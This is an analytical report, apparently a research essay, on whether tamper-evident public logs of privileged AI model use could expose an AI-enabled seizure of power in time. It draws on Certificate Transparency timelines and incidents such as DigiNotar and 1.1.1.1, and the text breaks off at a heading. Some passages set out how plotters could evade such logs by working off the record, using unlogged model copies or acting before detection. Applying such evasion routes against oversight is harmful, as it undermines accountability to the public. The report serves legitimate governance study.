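# Can public logs of AI use stop a fast seizure of power? Detection delays in Certificate Transparency and comparable cases

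## The question and how to measure it

Certificate Transparency is a system of public records for the digital certificates that secure websites. A certificate ties a web address to a cryptographic key, which lets a browser tell the real site from an impostor. Certificate authorities (CAs) issue the certificates, and browsers trust them to confirm who controls a website. There are several hundred CAs, and any of them can issue a certificate for any address, so one careless or hacked CA can give a stranger a working certificate for a bank's website. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari therefore expect a certificate to come with signed promises that public logs will list it. The logs are append-only, which means that an operator can add entries but cannot delete or rewrite old ones without the change being cryptographically detectable. Anyone can read the logs, and according to the Certificate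 Transparency project's website, services called monitors search them and alert site owners to certificates they never requested. Ben Laurie's article on Google's design of the system, *Certificate Transparency*, explains that the logs do not check whether a certificate is legitimate and that CAs remain responsible for cancelling bad ones. The Internet Engineering Task Force's specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, also states that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance".

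A frontier-access log would be a tamper-evident public record of privileged human use of the most capable AI models. It would apply the same after-the-fact transparency to AI, without requiring anyone's approval before an action. The concern is a power grab, meaning an illegitimate seizure of state power or of comparable control, including a coup by a sitting leader. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a few executives or officials with sole use of AI that outclasses human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy could take over even an established democracy. The question is whether, if the log showed what they were doing, anyone would notice soon enough to stop them.

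### The frontier-access log

Privileged access is access that ordinary users lack. Employees of AI companies use new models for weeks or months before the public does, and some use versions without the usual safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had an early version available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It also had "helpful-only" copies, which lack safeguards against harmful requests. Some insiders can also access a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy elsewhere.

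Forethought recommends that companies be open about who uses their AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. In high-stakes settings, trusted outsiders would get this information and the public would get a redacted version. A log entry based on this recommendation might give the user's role, the model, whether its safeguards were off, the computing power used and the stated purpose. The model's name may not show which version was used, however. *Safety cases we can check together* points out that frontier models carry no public build identity, so "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow might be different systems. It proposes publishing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each deployed version.

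The comparison with web certificates fails in two ways. Browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency reject a certificate unless it comes with promises from logs to record it, so a forger gains little by avoiding the logs. An executive loses nothing by running a model off the record, unless the company has closed every route to the model except one that records each use, a restriction Forethought suggests for models without guardrails. A certificate also names a website, whose owner can easily tell whether the certificate is genuine. An entry in a frontier-access log would name the user but not the victim, so readers would have to guess who the victim was.

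No public log of this kind exists as of December 2026. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found no standard procedure even for public reporting on the models that companies run internally. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, call for companies to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose roughly how many people have access to these models, and their levels of seniority and permission, but this would not reveal individual acts of misuse. The US government's early access to new models is also hard for outsiders to see, because the White House has decided not to publish the framework that governs it, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. Companies publish studies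 of how customers use their products, but no independent source can corroborate them, according to a researcher quoted in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*.

Outside evaluators see somewhat more, but slowly and in private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports on pilot reviews of internal AI use at Anthropic and OpenAI and describes them as limited in scope. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, recalls that for months only a handful of colleagues could see what companies had told them, all of it subject to redaction by the companies.

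A company also cannot publish what it does not record. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, written in 2025 from public materials, warned that companies appeared to leave much of their internal use unmonitored. OpenAI has since described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and researchers have begun to build tools for keeping records. *Right to History* (2026) presents a prototype that applies Certificate Transparency's methods to the actions of AI agents on a computer, and claims to be the first to do so. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a tamper-evident record that organisations would keep of their own decisions about a model, from the choice of training data to incident response. Neither is a public record of who used a powerful model.

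The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scheme for a US–China agreement on AI, comes closest to a full proposal. It would create a public database of every action that researchers take on the computing clusters used to develop new models. This database would record far more than an access log does, and by the plan's own "very rough" estimate, about two thirds of algorithmic advances would leak.

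Delaney and colleagues, by contrast, want companies to report on insider threats, including how many people have access at each tier, in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public account of the controls could help a malicious insider get round them. This is a good reason not to publish the controls. It seems a weaker reason to withhold log entries that give only a role, a model and a time, although a patient insider could still learn from them which uses are logged. Redaction might deal with that, but someone has to redact each entry before publication, and the misuse continues in the meantime.

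### Stopping a seizure and deterring one

Exposure might stop a seizure that has already begun if it leads a company to cut off the user's access, a court to issue an order, or officers to refuse to go along. The prospect of exposure might also deter somebody from trying. These two effects need different evidence. Whether exposure stops a seizure depends on whether the alarm comes early enough to interrupt the takeover, which can be measured in dates and hours. Deterrence depends on what the would-be usurper expects and fears, so a log too slow to stop anyone might still deter a person who doubts that the plan will work, and even a fast log might not deter a person who is confident that nobody will act on it.

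People may behave better when they expect scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 finding that employees tend to improve their performance when they anticipate an audit. But those employees presumably expected their employer to still be in charge after the audit, whereas a successful usurper would be in charge themselves. Forethought argues more hopefully that many potential usurpers may be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts. This is a conjecture about motives, and it concerns safeguards in general more than logs.

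### The timing condition

For exposure to stop a seizure, the whole response has to fit into the time available:

publication delay + notice delay + decision delay + enforcement delay < lead time

Bank card fraud illustrates each term. A thief copies a card number and tries it on a one-pound purchase. The *publication delay* is the time from that purchase until it appears on the statement. The *notice delay* runs from then until the cardholder has read the statement, realises the purchase is fraudulent and can call the bank. The *decision delay* is the time the bank's fraud desk takes to decide to block the card. The *enforcement delay* runs from that decision until the card stops working, which may take longer at a shop whose terminal is offline. Meanwhile, the thief is preparing to empty the account and move the money somewhere the bank cannot recover it. The *point of no return* is the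 moment the money is out of reach, and the *lead time* is the time from the one-pound purchase to that moment.

The designers of a frontier-access log can largely choose its publication delay. Laurie recounts that CAs would not accept waiting for a log to update all its copies before issuing a certificate, so Certificate Transparency's designers let the log return a signed promise at once and add the entry later, usually within 24 hours. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, confirms that even honest logs guarantee transparency only after that period. AI researchers would probably be just as reluctant to wait for a log before starting each session.

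The notice delay is harder to eliminate through engineering. As defined here, it ends only when someone able to raise the alarm recognises the entry as illegitimate, so a stranger finding it odd is not enough. Laurie remarks that certificate logs are useful only if someone is watching them. The decision delay depends on whoever has the authority to act, which might be a company's board, a regulator or a court. The enforcement delay ends when the misuse stops. Closing an account will not stop it if the user has already copied the weights to other machines.

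Suppose that entries appear after 24 hours, that a qualified reader needs 48 hours to recognise the suspicious one, that a board takes 12 hours to decide, and that engineers need 12 more to shut off the access. The delays total 96 hours, or four days. If the first logged act comes one day before the point of no return, the response arrives three days too late. Quicker readers would not rescue it, because publication alone has used up the day. If the first logged act comes six weeks before, the same response leaves 38 days to spare, and the notice delay could grow from two days to almost 40 before the response failed. (Six weeks is also how long Anthropic had Mythos Preview in internal use before announcing it.)

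Longer delays would make the logs too slow even in the six-week case. If the public learned of the first act only through a quarterly report, the publication delay could reach three months, not counting the time until someone read the report. A long notice delay would have the same effect. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report that calls for tamper-proof logging inside AI companies, includes a fictional scenario in which foreign agents corrupt a widely used AI programming tool and the company's researchers discover this nine months later. A notice delay that long would exceed most plausible lead times.

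Any of the delays can also be infinite. If the usurper controls the people who would have to decide on a response or enforce it, the response never arrives, however long the lead time. Forethought acknowledges a version of this problem, in which a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. The log can therefore stop a seizure only if the timing condition holds, which requires that somebody outside the plot still has the authority and the means to act.

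### Where lead time begins

Lead time runs from the first illegitimate act that the log would record, which may come long before the assault itself. A seizure of power that takes hours can therefore have a lead time of weeks or more. For example, if an official first uses a hacking model without authorisation in early March and takes over the capital in a single afternoon in early May, the lead time is about two months. Several of Forethought's scenarios follow this pattern, with a long period of exclusive access to AI before one short, decisive act.

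The lead time includes only preparation that the log captures. A plotter's talks with generals would leave no entry, nor would work on a stolen copy of the model in someone else's data centre. A plotter who did everything off the record until the final day would have a lead time of hours, however long the planning had taken. The lead time also excludes access that was legitimate at the time, even if it later proved useful.

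Early entries are also the hardest to interpret. Forethought notes that finding a weakness in a computer system is the first step towards both repairing and exploiting it, and that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions. If monitors pass over the first illegitimate entry and raise the alarm at the tenth, the time between the two counts towards the notice delay. A plot that starts early gives its opponents more time, but they may spend much of it looking at entries that seem innocent.

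This report measures delays the same way in every case, from forged web certificates and incidents at AI companies to blockchain takeovers, military coups and nuclear inspections. It counts from the first act that a public record showed, or would have shown, until somebody stopped the misuse, and compares the delays with the lead time.

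## How Certificate Transparency publishes certificates, and how they are revoked

Web security has written limits on both the publication delay and the enforcement delay. Browser makers limit how long a log may take to show a certificate, and a forum of CAs and browser makers limits how long a CA may take to cancel a bad one. For years, the limit was 24 hours for publication and, in serious cases, for cancellation. The publication limit has since fallen to one minute for newer logs, but the cancellation limit has not changed, and CAs sometimes miss it by days.

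### From request to browser check

When a bank wants a certificate for its login page, the CA first checks that the applicant controls the web address, for instance by asking it to place a random value in the address's public records. The CA then signs a *precertificate* and sends it to several logs. This is a draft with the same contents as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. Under Certificate Transparency's original specification, RFC 6962 of 2013, signing a bad precertificate counts as issuing a bad certificate. The IETF's revision, RFC 9162 of 2021, keeps that rule and adds that anyone who sees a precertificate can reasonably presume that the certificate exists. A bank that finds a stranger's precertificate for its own address can therefore complain immediately, even if it hasn't seen the certificate in use.

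Each log checks that the precertificate traces back to a CA on its list and returns its signed promise, a *signed certificate timestamp* (SCT). The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, leaves out the marker, signs the result and gives it to the bank. A CA may send the precertificate to more logs than it needs and keep the first SCTs it receives, so an entry can appear in extra logs.

To keep its promise, the log adds the entry to a Merkle tree. It computes a hash of every entry, then a hash of each neighbouring pair of hashes, then of each pair of those, until a single hash remains at the top. It signs this top hash together with the time to produce a *signed tree head*. Altering or deleting any old entry would change the top hash, which exposes the tampering. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log supplies the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the top hash from that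 entry. The proof takes three hashes in a tree of eight entries and about 30 in a tree of a billion, because each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. A similar proof shows that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's.

When a customer opens the login page, the browser checks for SCTs. Chrome requires them from two different logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. At least two separate organisations must run those logs. Without SCTs, the user sees a full-page warning instead of the site, according to the Chromium project's page on Certificate Transparency.

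Chrome checks the logs' signatures at this point but does not wait for the entry to appear in a log. RFC 6962 leaves the search for the entry to a separate, later check so that a slow or broken log does not delay connections. A certificate therefore works as soon as it has enough SCTs, which may be before anybody can find it in a log.

A copy of Chrome stops enforcing the SCT requirement if it has received no updated list of logs for 70 days, so a badly outdated browser will accept a certificate with no SCTs. Chrome's rules also allow a CA to issue an unlogged certificate, which fails in Chrome but works in any software that does not check for SCTs.

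### How late an entry may appear

The *maximum merge delay* (MMD) is the longest a log may take to add a certificate after promising to do so. RFC 6962 requires a log to include a certificate within its MMD but gives no figure, and the IETF set no limit in RFC 9162 either, to allow for experiments. Browser makers set the limit instead. Apple accepts an RFC 6962 log only if its MMD is 24 hours or less.

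*End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), written for Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that also runs logs, reports several incidents in which important logs exceeded their MMD. Browsers can stop trusting such a log, which punishes the operator and inconveniences everyone who relied on the log. But the certificate that appeared late may well keep working, because Chrome still counts SCTs that a log issued before its removal if at least one other SCT comes from a log in good standing.

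It also turned out to be unclear what a log has to do before the deadline. In 2018 a log called Yeti, run by the CA DigiCert, had signed its tree heads on time while some monitors could not download the entries. Joyce (2018), in *Maximum Merge Delay*, opened a discussion on the mailing list where browser makers and log operators argue about the rules. Joyce, who worked on Google's monitoring, showed that a log could satisfy the letter of RFC 6962 and still take almost 48 hours:

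- At hour 0 the log issues an SCT.
- At 23:59 it signs a tree head that includes the certificate, but keeps the tree head private.
- At 47:58 it publishes this tree head, which is just under 24 hours old and so still meets a separate rule on freshness.

Joyce wanted the maximum merge delay (MMD) to cover publishing the tree head as well as signing it. Andrew Ayer, another participant, agreed, because nobody can verify an entry until the tree head is published. Ayer also suggested that any time when monitors could not retrieve an overdue certificate should count as downtime under the log's 99% uptime requirement. (One per cent of a 30-day month is about seven hours.) Ryan Hurst preferred to keep the two separate, with the MMD measuring what the log did internally and uptime measuring whether others could reach it, but he also found a 48-hour gap unacceptable.

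Alex Cohn raised a harder case. A malicious log operator could publish tree heads and proofs on time and hide one entry by returning an error only when someone requested it. Joyce replied that a log could not hide an entry from Google, whose tools download and republish every entry from the logs. But Joyce conceded that the tools had not yet started on Yeti, because Chrome had not finished adding it. An honest log that blocks requests can look much the same from outside. DigiCert's Jeremy Rowley said that download requests had jumped from about 10 an hour to 600,000, and asked whether blocking their source would count as being unavailable to that monitor.

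In May 2026, a log operator disputed evidence that its log, then awaiting admission to Chrome's list, had merged an entry too late. *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, 2026) had found entries whose timestamps implied the delay. The operator replied that it had never sent anyone SCTs for those entries, so it had not broken a promise. Ayer argued that a signed tree head covering a timestamped entry is enough proof. Chrome sometimes stops trusting a CA's certificates from a certain date onwards and uses the earliest SCT to date them, so a log that colluded with the CA could backdate its SCTs and hide the signatures from auditors. Ayer thought the breach too short to justify rejecting the log, but wanted future breaches to remain provable.

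Philippe Boneff replied that the MMD means something different for logs like this one, which include an entry before sending its SCT. If someone holds an SCT from such a log and cannot find the entry, the likely cause is an outage.

Logs of this second type are replacing the older ones. They follow a design called static-ct-api, which Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023. Aas explains that CAs still submit precertificates, but the log replies only after it has added them to the tree in a batch. Sunlight, one implementation, adds a batch every second, and CAs wait about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 at most, according to *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*. Monitors read the log as fixed files of 256 entries, which ordinary web caches can serve, so a surge of downloads is less likely to overwhelm the log.

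In principle these logs have no merge delay, but browser makers still allow them a short one. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) explains that the SCT needs to contain only the entry's position in the log. A log could therefore assign the position, send the SCT and publish the entry a little later. Even an honest log's files also take time to spread through caches. Chrome first proposed an MMD of ten seconds in *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2024), but one reader objected that this would rule out useful savings in running costs. Chrome settled on one minute, which is now the maximum for these logs in both its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* and Apple's rules.

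Cost drove the change more than speed did. Let's Encrypt was paying close to a million dollars a year to host its older logs, and by 2025 it was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in 2013. It planned to stop writing to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and to shut them down on 28 February 2026. As a safety measure, Chrome at first required every certificate to have at least one SCT from an older log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that requirement, and Chrome's current policy no longer includes it.

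Older logs still count, however, and an intruder who controls a CA's systems could choose two that are still running and use the full 24 hours they allow before publication. If a log then overran its MMD, Chrome's staff might need a further day to respond. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes automatic checks in near real time, followed up by engineers who aim to respond within 24 hours.

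### One fraudulent certificate, hour by hour

In the table's example, an attacker tricks a CA into issuing a certificate for the bank's login page at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The table assumes that each log takes the full time it is allowed (a log may well be faster), that the bank's monitor downloads new entries every hour, and that the bank's security staff take five hours to confirm that nobody at the bank ordered the certificate.

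| Event | Older log | Newer log |
|---|---|---|
| CA submits the precertificate | Monday 09:00 | Monday 09:00 |
| Log returns the SCT | At once | Within about two seconds |
| Attacker's copy of the login page goes live | Monday 09:10 | Monday 09:10 |
| Entry appears in the log | Tuesday 09:00 | Monday 09:01 |
| Monitor alerts the bank | Tuesday 10:00 | Monday 10:00 |
| Bank recognises the fraud | Tuesday 15:00 | Monday 15:00 |

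With either log, Chrome opens the attacker's page without a warning from 09:10 on Monday. With the older log, customers could type their passwords into the page for almost 24 hours before anyone outside the CA and the log operator could see the entry. With the newer log, the longest delay is the bank's five hours. Many site owners would need more than five hours. The unauthorised certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1, for example, went unnoticed for far longer.

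### Merkle Tree Certificates

A proposal from engineers at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys would do away with the merge delay entirely. In today's system a CA certifies a site first and asks the logs to record it afterwards. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft standard from July 2026, reverse the order:

1. The CA checks the application and adds an entry to a log that it runs itself.
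2. The CA signs the current state of the log, and this signature certifies every entry in it.
3. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that the CA has only added to the log and has not rewritten it. They then sign the same state.
4. The CA assembles the certificate from the site's details, a proof that the entry is in the log, and the signatures.

The browser uses the proof to recompute the top hash for the batch of entries and checks that enough trusted cosigners have signed that hash. A certificate left out of the log would not contain a valid proof, so the browser would reject it.

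The entry must now exist before the certificate can work, which removes the merge delay and the argument over what the MMD requires. Whether anyone can read the entry depends on the cosigners. A "witness" checks only that successive versions of the log are consistent, and a dishonest CA could pass that check while refusing to show an entry to anyone. A "mirror" keeps a full copy of the log. If browsers require a mirror's signature, monitors can look for the entry there, as long as the mirror stays online. Without that requirement, monitors can still see that an entry is missing at a particular position. Browsers can then reject the certificate at that position, or all certificates in a range of positions, without knowing what they say.

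Quick detection is a side benefit here too. In one standard scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, a signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 in the most compact current schemes. At that size, a CA's signature and two SCTs would add 7,260 bytes to the start of a connection. In the draft, one set of signatures covers a whole batch of certificates. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that if a large CA signed its log every two seconds, a batch would hold about 2,500 certificates, and the proof that a certificate belongs to the batch would be 384 bytes.

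As with today's logs, the bank would still have to notice a fraudulent entry and get the certificate revoked. An AI company could likewise open a session with a restricted model only after the log contained an entry for it, though this would still be a weaker safeguard than requiring someone to approve the session first.

### Revocation

A CA has to revoke a certificate to cancel it before it expires. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, sets the deadlines in its Baseline Requirements. A CA has 24 hours if the certificate's private key has leaked, if the site's owner never authorised the certificate, or if the check on who controls the address proves unreliable. It has five days for most other faults, such as an incorrect company name. The bank's fraudulent certificate falls under the 24-hour rule. If the bank calls the CA as soon as it recognises the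 fraud, at 15:00 on Tuesday, the CA may take until 15:00 on Wednesday, 54 hours after the precertificate. Faster logging with the newer log cuts the total by a day to 30 hours, including the 24 hours the CA is allowed for revocation.

A revoked certificate keeps working in browsers until they get the revocation information. CAs have long published revocation lists, but these grew too large for browsers to download on each visit. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser query the CA about one certificate at a time. However, CAs' servers sometimes failed, and the login pages of hotel and airport networks often blocked the query. Refusing to connect in these cases would have cut users off from legitimate sites, so most browsers ignored the failure and opened the page. This made the check nearly useless against a serious attacker, because anyone able to divert a bank's customers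 to a false site can usually block their queries to the CA as well.

A site could instead fetch a recent OCSP answer and attach it to the connection, a practice called stapling. An attacker with a revoked certificate would leave the answer out, and few sites used the option that made stapling compulsory. OCSP also revealed to CAs which sites people were visiting, and it was expensive to run. The forum made it optional for CAs in 2024, and Let's Encrypt switched off its service in August 2025. *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026) announced that Chrome 148 no longer counts SCTs that arrive inside an OCSP answer, which was one of OCSP's last minor uses. Fewer than one in ten million connections used this method.

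Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to browsers in advance. Chrome's list covers only some revocations. Mozilla's CRLite, which desktop versions of Firefox have used since 2025, aims to cover every revocation of a publicly logged certificate by compressing them into a filter small enough to send to every user. A simple filter would catch all the revoked certificates but also flag some valid ones by mistake. Because Certificate Transparency logs supply a nearly complete list of certificates, Mozilla can find these mistakes beforehand and correct for them. Blocking a single query no longer helps the attacker, who would have to keep the browser from updating. However, browsers must wait for the next update to learn of a new revocation, which adds some hours to the enforcement delay.

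The forum has also been shortening the lives of certificates, so that less depends on revocation. DeBlasio (2026), in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, notes that certificates issued from 15 March 2026 may last at most 200 days. The previous maximum was 398, and the forum has scheduled cuts to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029. CAs need not revoke certificates that last a week or less. Unlike revocation, expiry does not require anyone to notice a problem or decide to act, and an attacker cannot block it. But an attacker with a new certificate can use it for its whole term, and even a week is longer than either revocation deadline. Access to an AI model could lapse in the same way unless someone outside the user's control renewed it. To interrupt a seizure of power that takes hours, access would have to lapse within hours.

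### DigiCert's missed deadline

In July 2024 DigiCert had to revoke tens of thousands of certificates within 24 hours, and took about five days. The fault was small. To prove control of a web address, some customers had placed a random value in the address's public records, and DigiCert had failed to put an underscore in front of the value. The underscore keeps the value from coinciding with an ordinary site name that somebody else might control. Without it the check was unreliable, so the 24-hour rule applied. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, a report on Mozilla's public incident tracker, gives the sequence of events in Coordinated Universal Time:

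- **29 July, 02:17.** DigiCert publishes a preliminary report of the fault.
- **29 July, 22:36.** It finishes identifying the certificates and tells customers that it will revoke them within 24 hours.
- **30 July, 02:10 to 12:56.** Customers and browser makers discuss the effect on critical infrastructure with DigiCert.
- **30 July, 11:33.** DigiCert learns that a customer, Alegeus Technologies, has asked a federal court for a temporary order against revocation.
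- **30 July, about 19:00.** The court grants the order.
- **30 July, 19:52.** DigiCert decides to delay revocation for everyone, by up to 120 hours in total.
- **3 August, 19:30 or 20:47.** DigiCert finishes revoking all 83,267 website certificates. (It gave both times in the same thread.)

By either figure, DigiCert took almost 120 hours from the notice to customers. It took nearly six days from the preliminary report, because it started counting only when it had the list of certificates. Rowley acknowledged that the rules are ambiguous about when to start counting and said that DigiCert had always started at this point.

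Customers objected mainly that they could not replace their certificates in a day. Most still replaced them by hand, and even some with automatic systems could not do it that quickly. DigiCert had sent notices by email and telephone and posted them on its status page and in its management console, but some customers took the email for a phishing attempt and others never saw a notice. Once DigiCert agreed to consider exceptions, so many customers reported exceptional circumstances that its staff could not review the reports. On 1 August it stopped trying to review them and left every certificate unrevoked until the new deadline, unless the customer had already replaced it.

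The court order explains only part of the delay, since it protected one customer's certificates and DigiCert postponed revocation for all customers affected. A commenter on the tracker pointed out that DigiCert's standard agreement let it revoke without notice when industry rules required it, and asked whether it had defended that right in court. DigiCert referred to the public court record and said its lawyers would not let it add anything. Another commenter thought DigiCert's mistake was warning customers before revoking, because after revocation there would have been nothing left to argue about. Revoking without warning might have complied with the rules, but it would have broken thousands of sites at once, including some that belonged to critical services.

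Browser makers could have insisted on the deadline but did not. Chrome's representative told DigiCert that Chrome could not grant exceptions to the forum's rules, that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and that a late revocation was not by itself grounds for punishment. The representative agreed that the customers' difficulties were real but worried that such delays were becoming routine. In its final report, DigiCert proposed a single remedy, a feature that lets a CA tell customers' software to renew certificates early. Critics noted that this would do little for customers without such software.

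These five days are a poor guide to how quickly a CA can revoke one forged certificate. DigiCert was dealing with more than 83,000 real customers' certificates at once, and the thread describes no attack that would have made the delay look dangerous. No legitimate customer would have asked for more time to replace the bank's fraudulent certificate. The case is more informative about cutting off access that legitimate organisations depend on. DigiCert had the authority, the technical means and a written duty to act within a day, but it changed its mind less than three hours before the deadline. The court ordered a delay less than eight hours after DigiCert heard of the request. An official whose access to an AI model was about to end could ask a court for the same kind of delay.

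## DigiNotar and 1.1.1.1: how long unauthorised certificates went unnoticed

When DigiCert started its 24-hour clock, it already had a full list of the certificates it had to revoke. In two other cases, almost all the delay came before anyone who could raise the alarm knew the certificates existed. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA unconnected with DigiCert, and issued a certificate that somebody then used to intercept Iranians' email. Public logs did not yet exist. In 2024 and 2025 Fina, a Croatian CA, issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that the network company Cloudflare uses for a public service. Those certificates were publicly logged, but it took far longer than in the DigiNotar case for anyone to raise the alarm.

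### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar issued certificates for websites and for Dutch government services such as vehicle registration. On 17 June 2011 an intruder got into its web servers, which ran outdated software, and two weeks later reached the servers that issued certificates. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructed what followed:

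- **10 July.** The intruder issues the first fraudulent certificates, including one that covers all of Google's addresses under google.com.
- **19 July.** A routine check that had stopped working runs again and turns up certificates missing from DigiNotar's administrative records. Staff start revoking them.
- **4 August.** Mass interception of Google users in Iran begins.
- **28 August.** A Gmail user in Iran posts a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google support forum.
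- **29 August.** DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate at 19:09, Dutch time.
- **3 September.** The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar. Most browser makers that had not yet done so follow.

The public alarm came seven weeks after the intruder issued the Google certificate, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening. By then, the interception had been running for more than 25 days. For the timing condition, the lead time was the roughly 24 days between the issue of the certificate and the start of mass interception, and the response took almost 50 days.

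The number of victims is estimated from queries to DigiNotar's server. Browsers that received the Google certificate checked with the server whether it was still valid, and these queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call this a very rough guide to the number of people. Several users can share an address, one user can have several addresses, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent the query.

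Revoking the certificate could not recover what the attacker had already taken. In Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, Prins (2011) warned that the attacker could have captured login cookies as well as emails. A login cookie keeps a user signed in, so anyone with a copy can open the mailbox and read the stored messages. They can also use the mailbox to reset the victim's Facebook or Twitter password. These cookies stayed valid for some time, and Prins advised everyone in Iran to at least log out of Google and preferably change their passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder aimed to spy on a large number of people in Iran. If so, the intruder had succeeded weeks before the alarm. The number of affected addresses was still growing on 29 August, so the revocation probably spared some people, but it came too late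 for the roughly 300,000 already affected.

### What DigiNotar knew

DigiNotar's staff discovered the break-in 16 days before the mass interception began. By 27 July they had revoked 332 certificates, but not the one used against Google's users, whose serial number did not appear in the CA system's records. The intruder had full control of the servers, which stored their own activity logs, and had deleted or altered records there. Fox-IT later identified 531 fraudulent certificates and could not rule out more.

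On 28 July DigiNotar found that somebody in Iran had been checking whether a fraudulent certificate was still valid, but at the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the incident. DigiNotar had called in an outside security firm, but the public learned of the break-in only on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar did.

During those weeks, DigiNotar's server received more than 650,000 queries about a single serial number that was not in its records. Each time it returned "good", the standard response for an unknown certificate. Evidence of a huge attack was therefore accumulating in the company's own files from 4 August. When Fox-IT arrived on 30 August, it set up monitoring for queries about serial numbers missing from the records.

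The alarm came instead from an extra check that Chrome made on certificates for Google's own sites. A public log would have given Google a much earlier chance to notice. With the delays in the earlier example of a bank's certificate and an older log (a day to publish, six hours to notice and a day to revoke), DigiNotar would have revoked the certificate by 13 July, three weeks before the mass interception began.

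That calculation assumes the attacker would still have waited until August. An attacker who expected Google to see the log entry would have had good reason to start at once. They would then have had up to 54 hours before the revocation, which would have been much better for Google's users than 25 days but would not have prevented the interception. Someone misusing a certificate or an AI model can often shorten the lead time by acting sooner.

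### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare's service at 1.1.1.1 translates website names into the numeric addresses computers use to find each other. Many devices contact it over an encrypted connection and check its certificate first. Someone with a false certificate and the ability to divert a user's traffic could read these lookups, or answer them falsely and send the user to an impostor's website.

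Fina issued twelve such certificates without Cloudflare's permission. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina explained that they were internal tests in which its staff had entered the wrong IP address. Fina issued the earliest on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. It revoked four others within five minutes of issue and four more after 19 to 42 days. The remaining three were still valid when someone raised the alarm in September 2025. The oldest of these, issued on 24 May 2025, lasted 102 days.

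The table follows the alarm from the first public post to the last revocation, using Cloudflare's times in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event | Hours since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, 05:23 | A post on Hacker News, a discussion site, points to a possible unauthorised certificate | 0 |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Somebody reports it to Cloudflare through its channel for security flaws, and Cloudflare misclassifies the report | 23 |
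| 3 September, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives another report and misclassifies that too | 45 |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team picks up a report on a public mailing list | 54 |
| 3 September, 12:16 | Cloudflare notifies Fina, Microsoft and an EU trust service provider | 55 |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates | 64 |
| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last of the twelve | 73 |

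The publication delay should have been at most a day, if the logs kept to their limits. The post on Hacker News came 561 days, about eighteen and a half months, after the first certificate. By the strict definition, the notice delay lasted two days longer, until Cloudflare's team saw the report, because only Cloudflare could be certain that it had not ordered the certificates. Two more days hardly matter after eighteen months, but in a seizure of power that takes hours, two misclassified reports could use up all the available time.

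The decision and enforcement delays are hard to separate because Cloudflare's timeline does not show when Microsoft or Fina decided to act. Counted from when Cloudflare's team picked up the report, the combined delay was about ten and a half hours for Microsoft's block and nineteen and a half for Fina's revocations. Microsoft's block also needed time to reach individual computers, and Cloudflare advised IT managers to check their own machines.

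Fina met the 24-hour deadline for revocation by both its own account and Cloudflare's. *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic's report for Fina on Mozilla's incident tracker, records Cloudflare's first message at 14:03, almost two hours later than Cloudflare's timeline does. Perincic's summary says that a message from Microsoft brought the matter to Fina's attention, even though it arrived more than two hours after Cloudflare's. Fina may have paid more attention to Microsoft because Microsoft's software trusted its certificates.

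For most of the 561 days, none of the certificates was valid. By Cloudflare's dates, at least one was valid on about 144 of those days, mostly in the autumn of 2024 and the summer of 2025. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve before the public post raised the alarm, so outside scrutiny led to only three of the revocations. Those three had been valid for about 99, 45 and 6 days when the post appeared.

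### Why Cloudflare missed them

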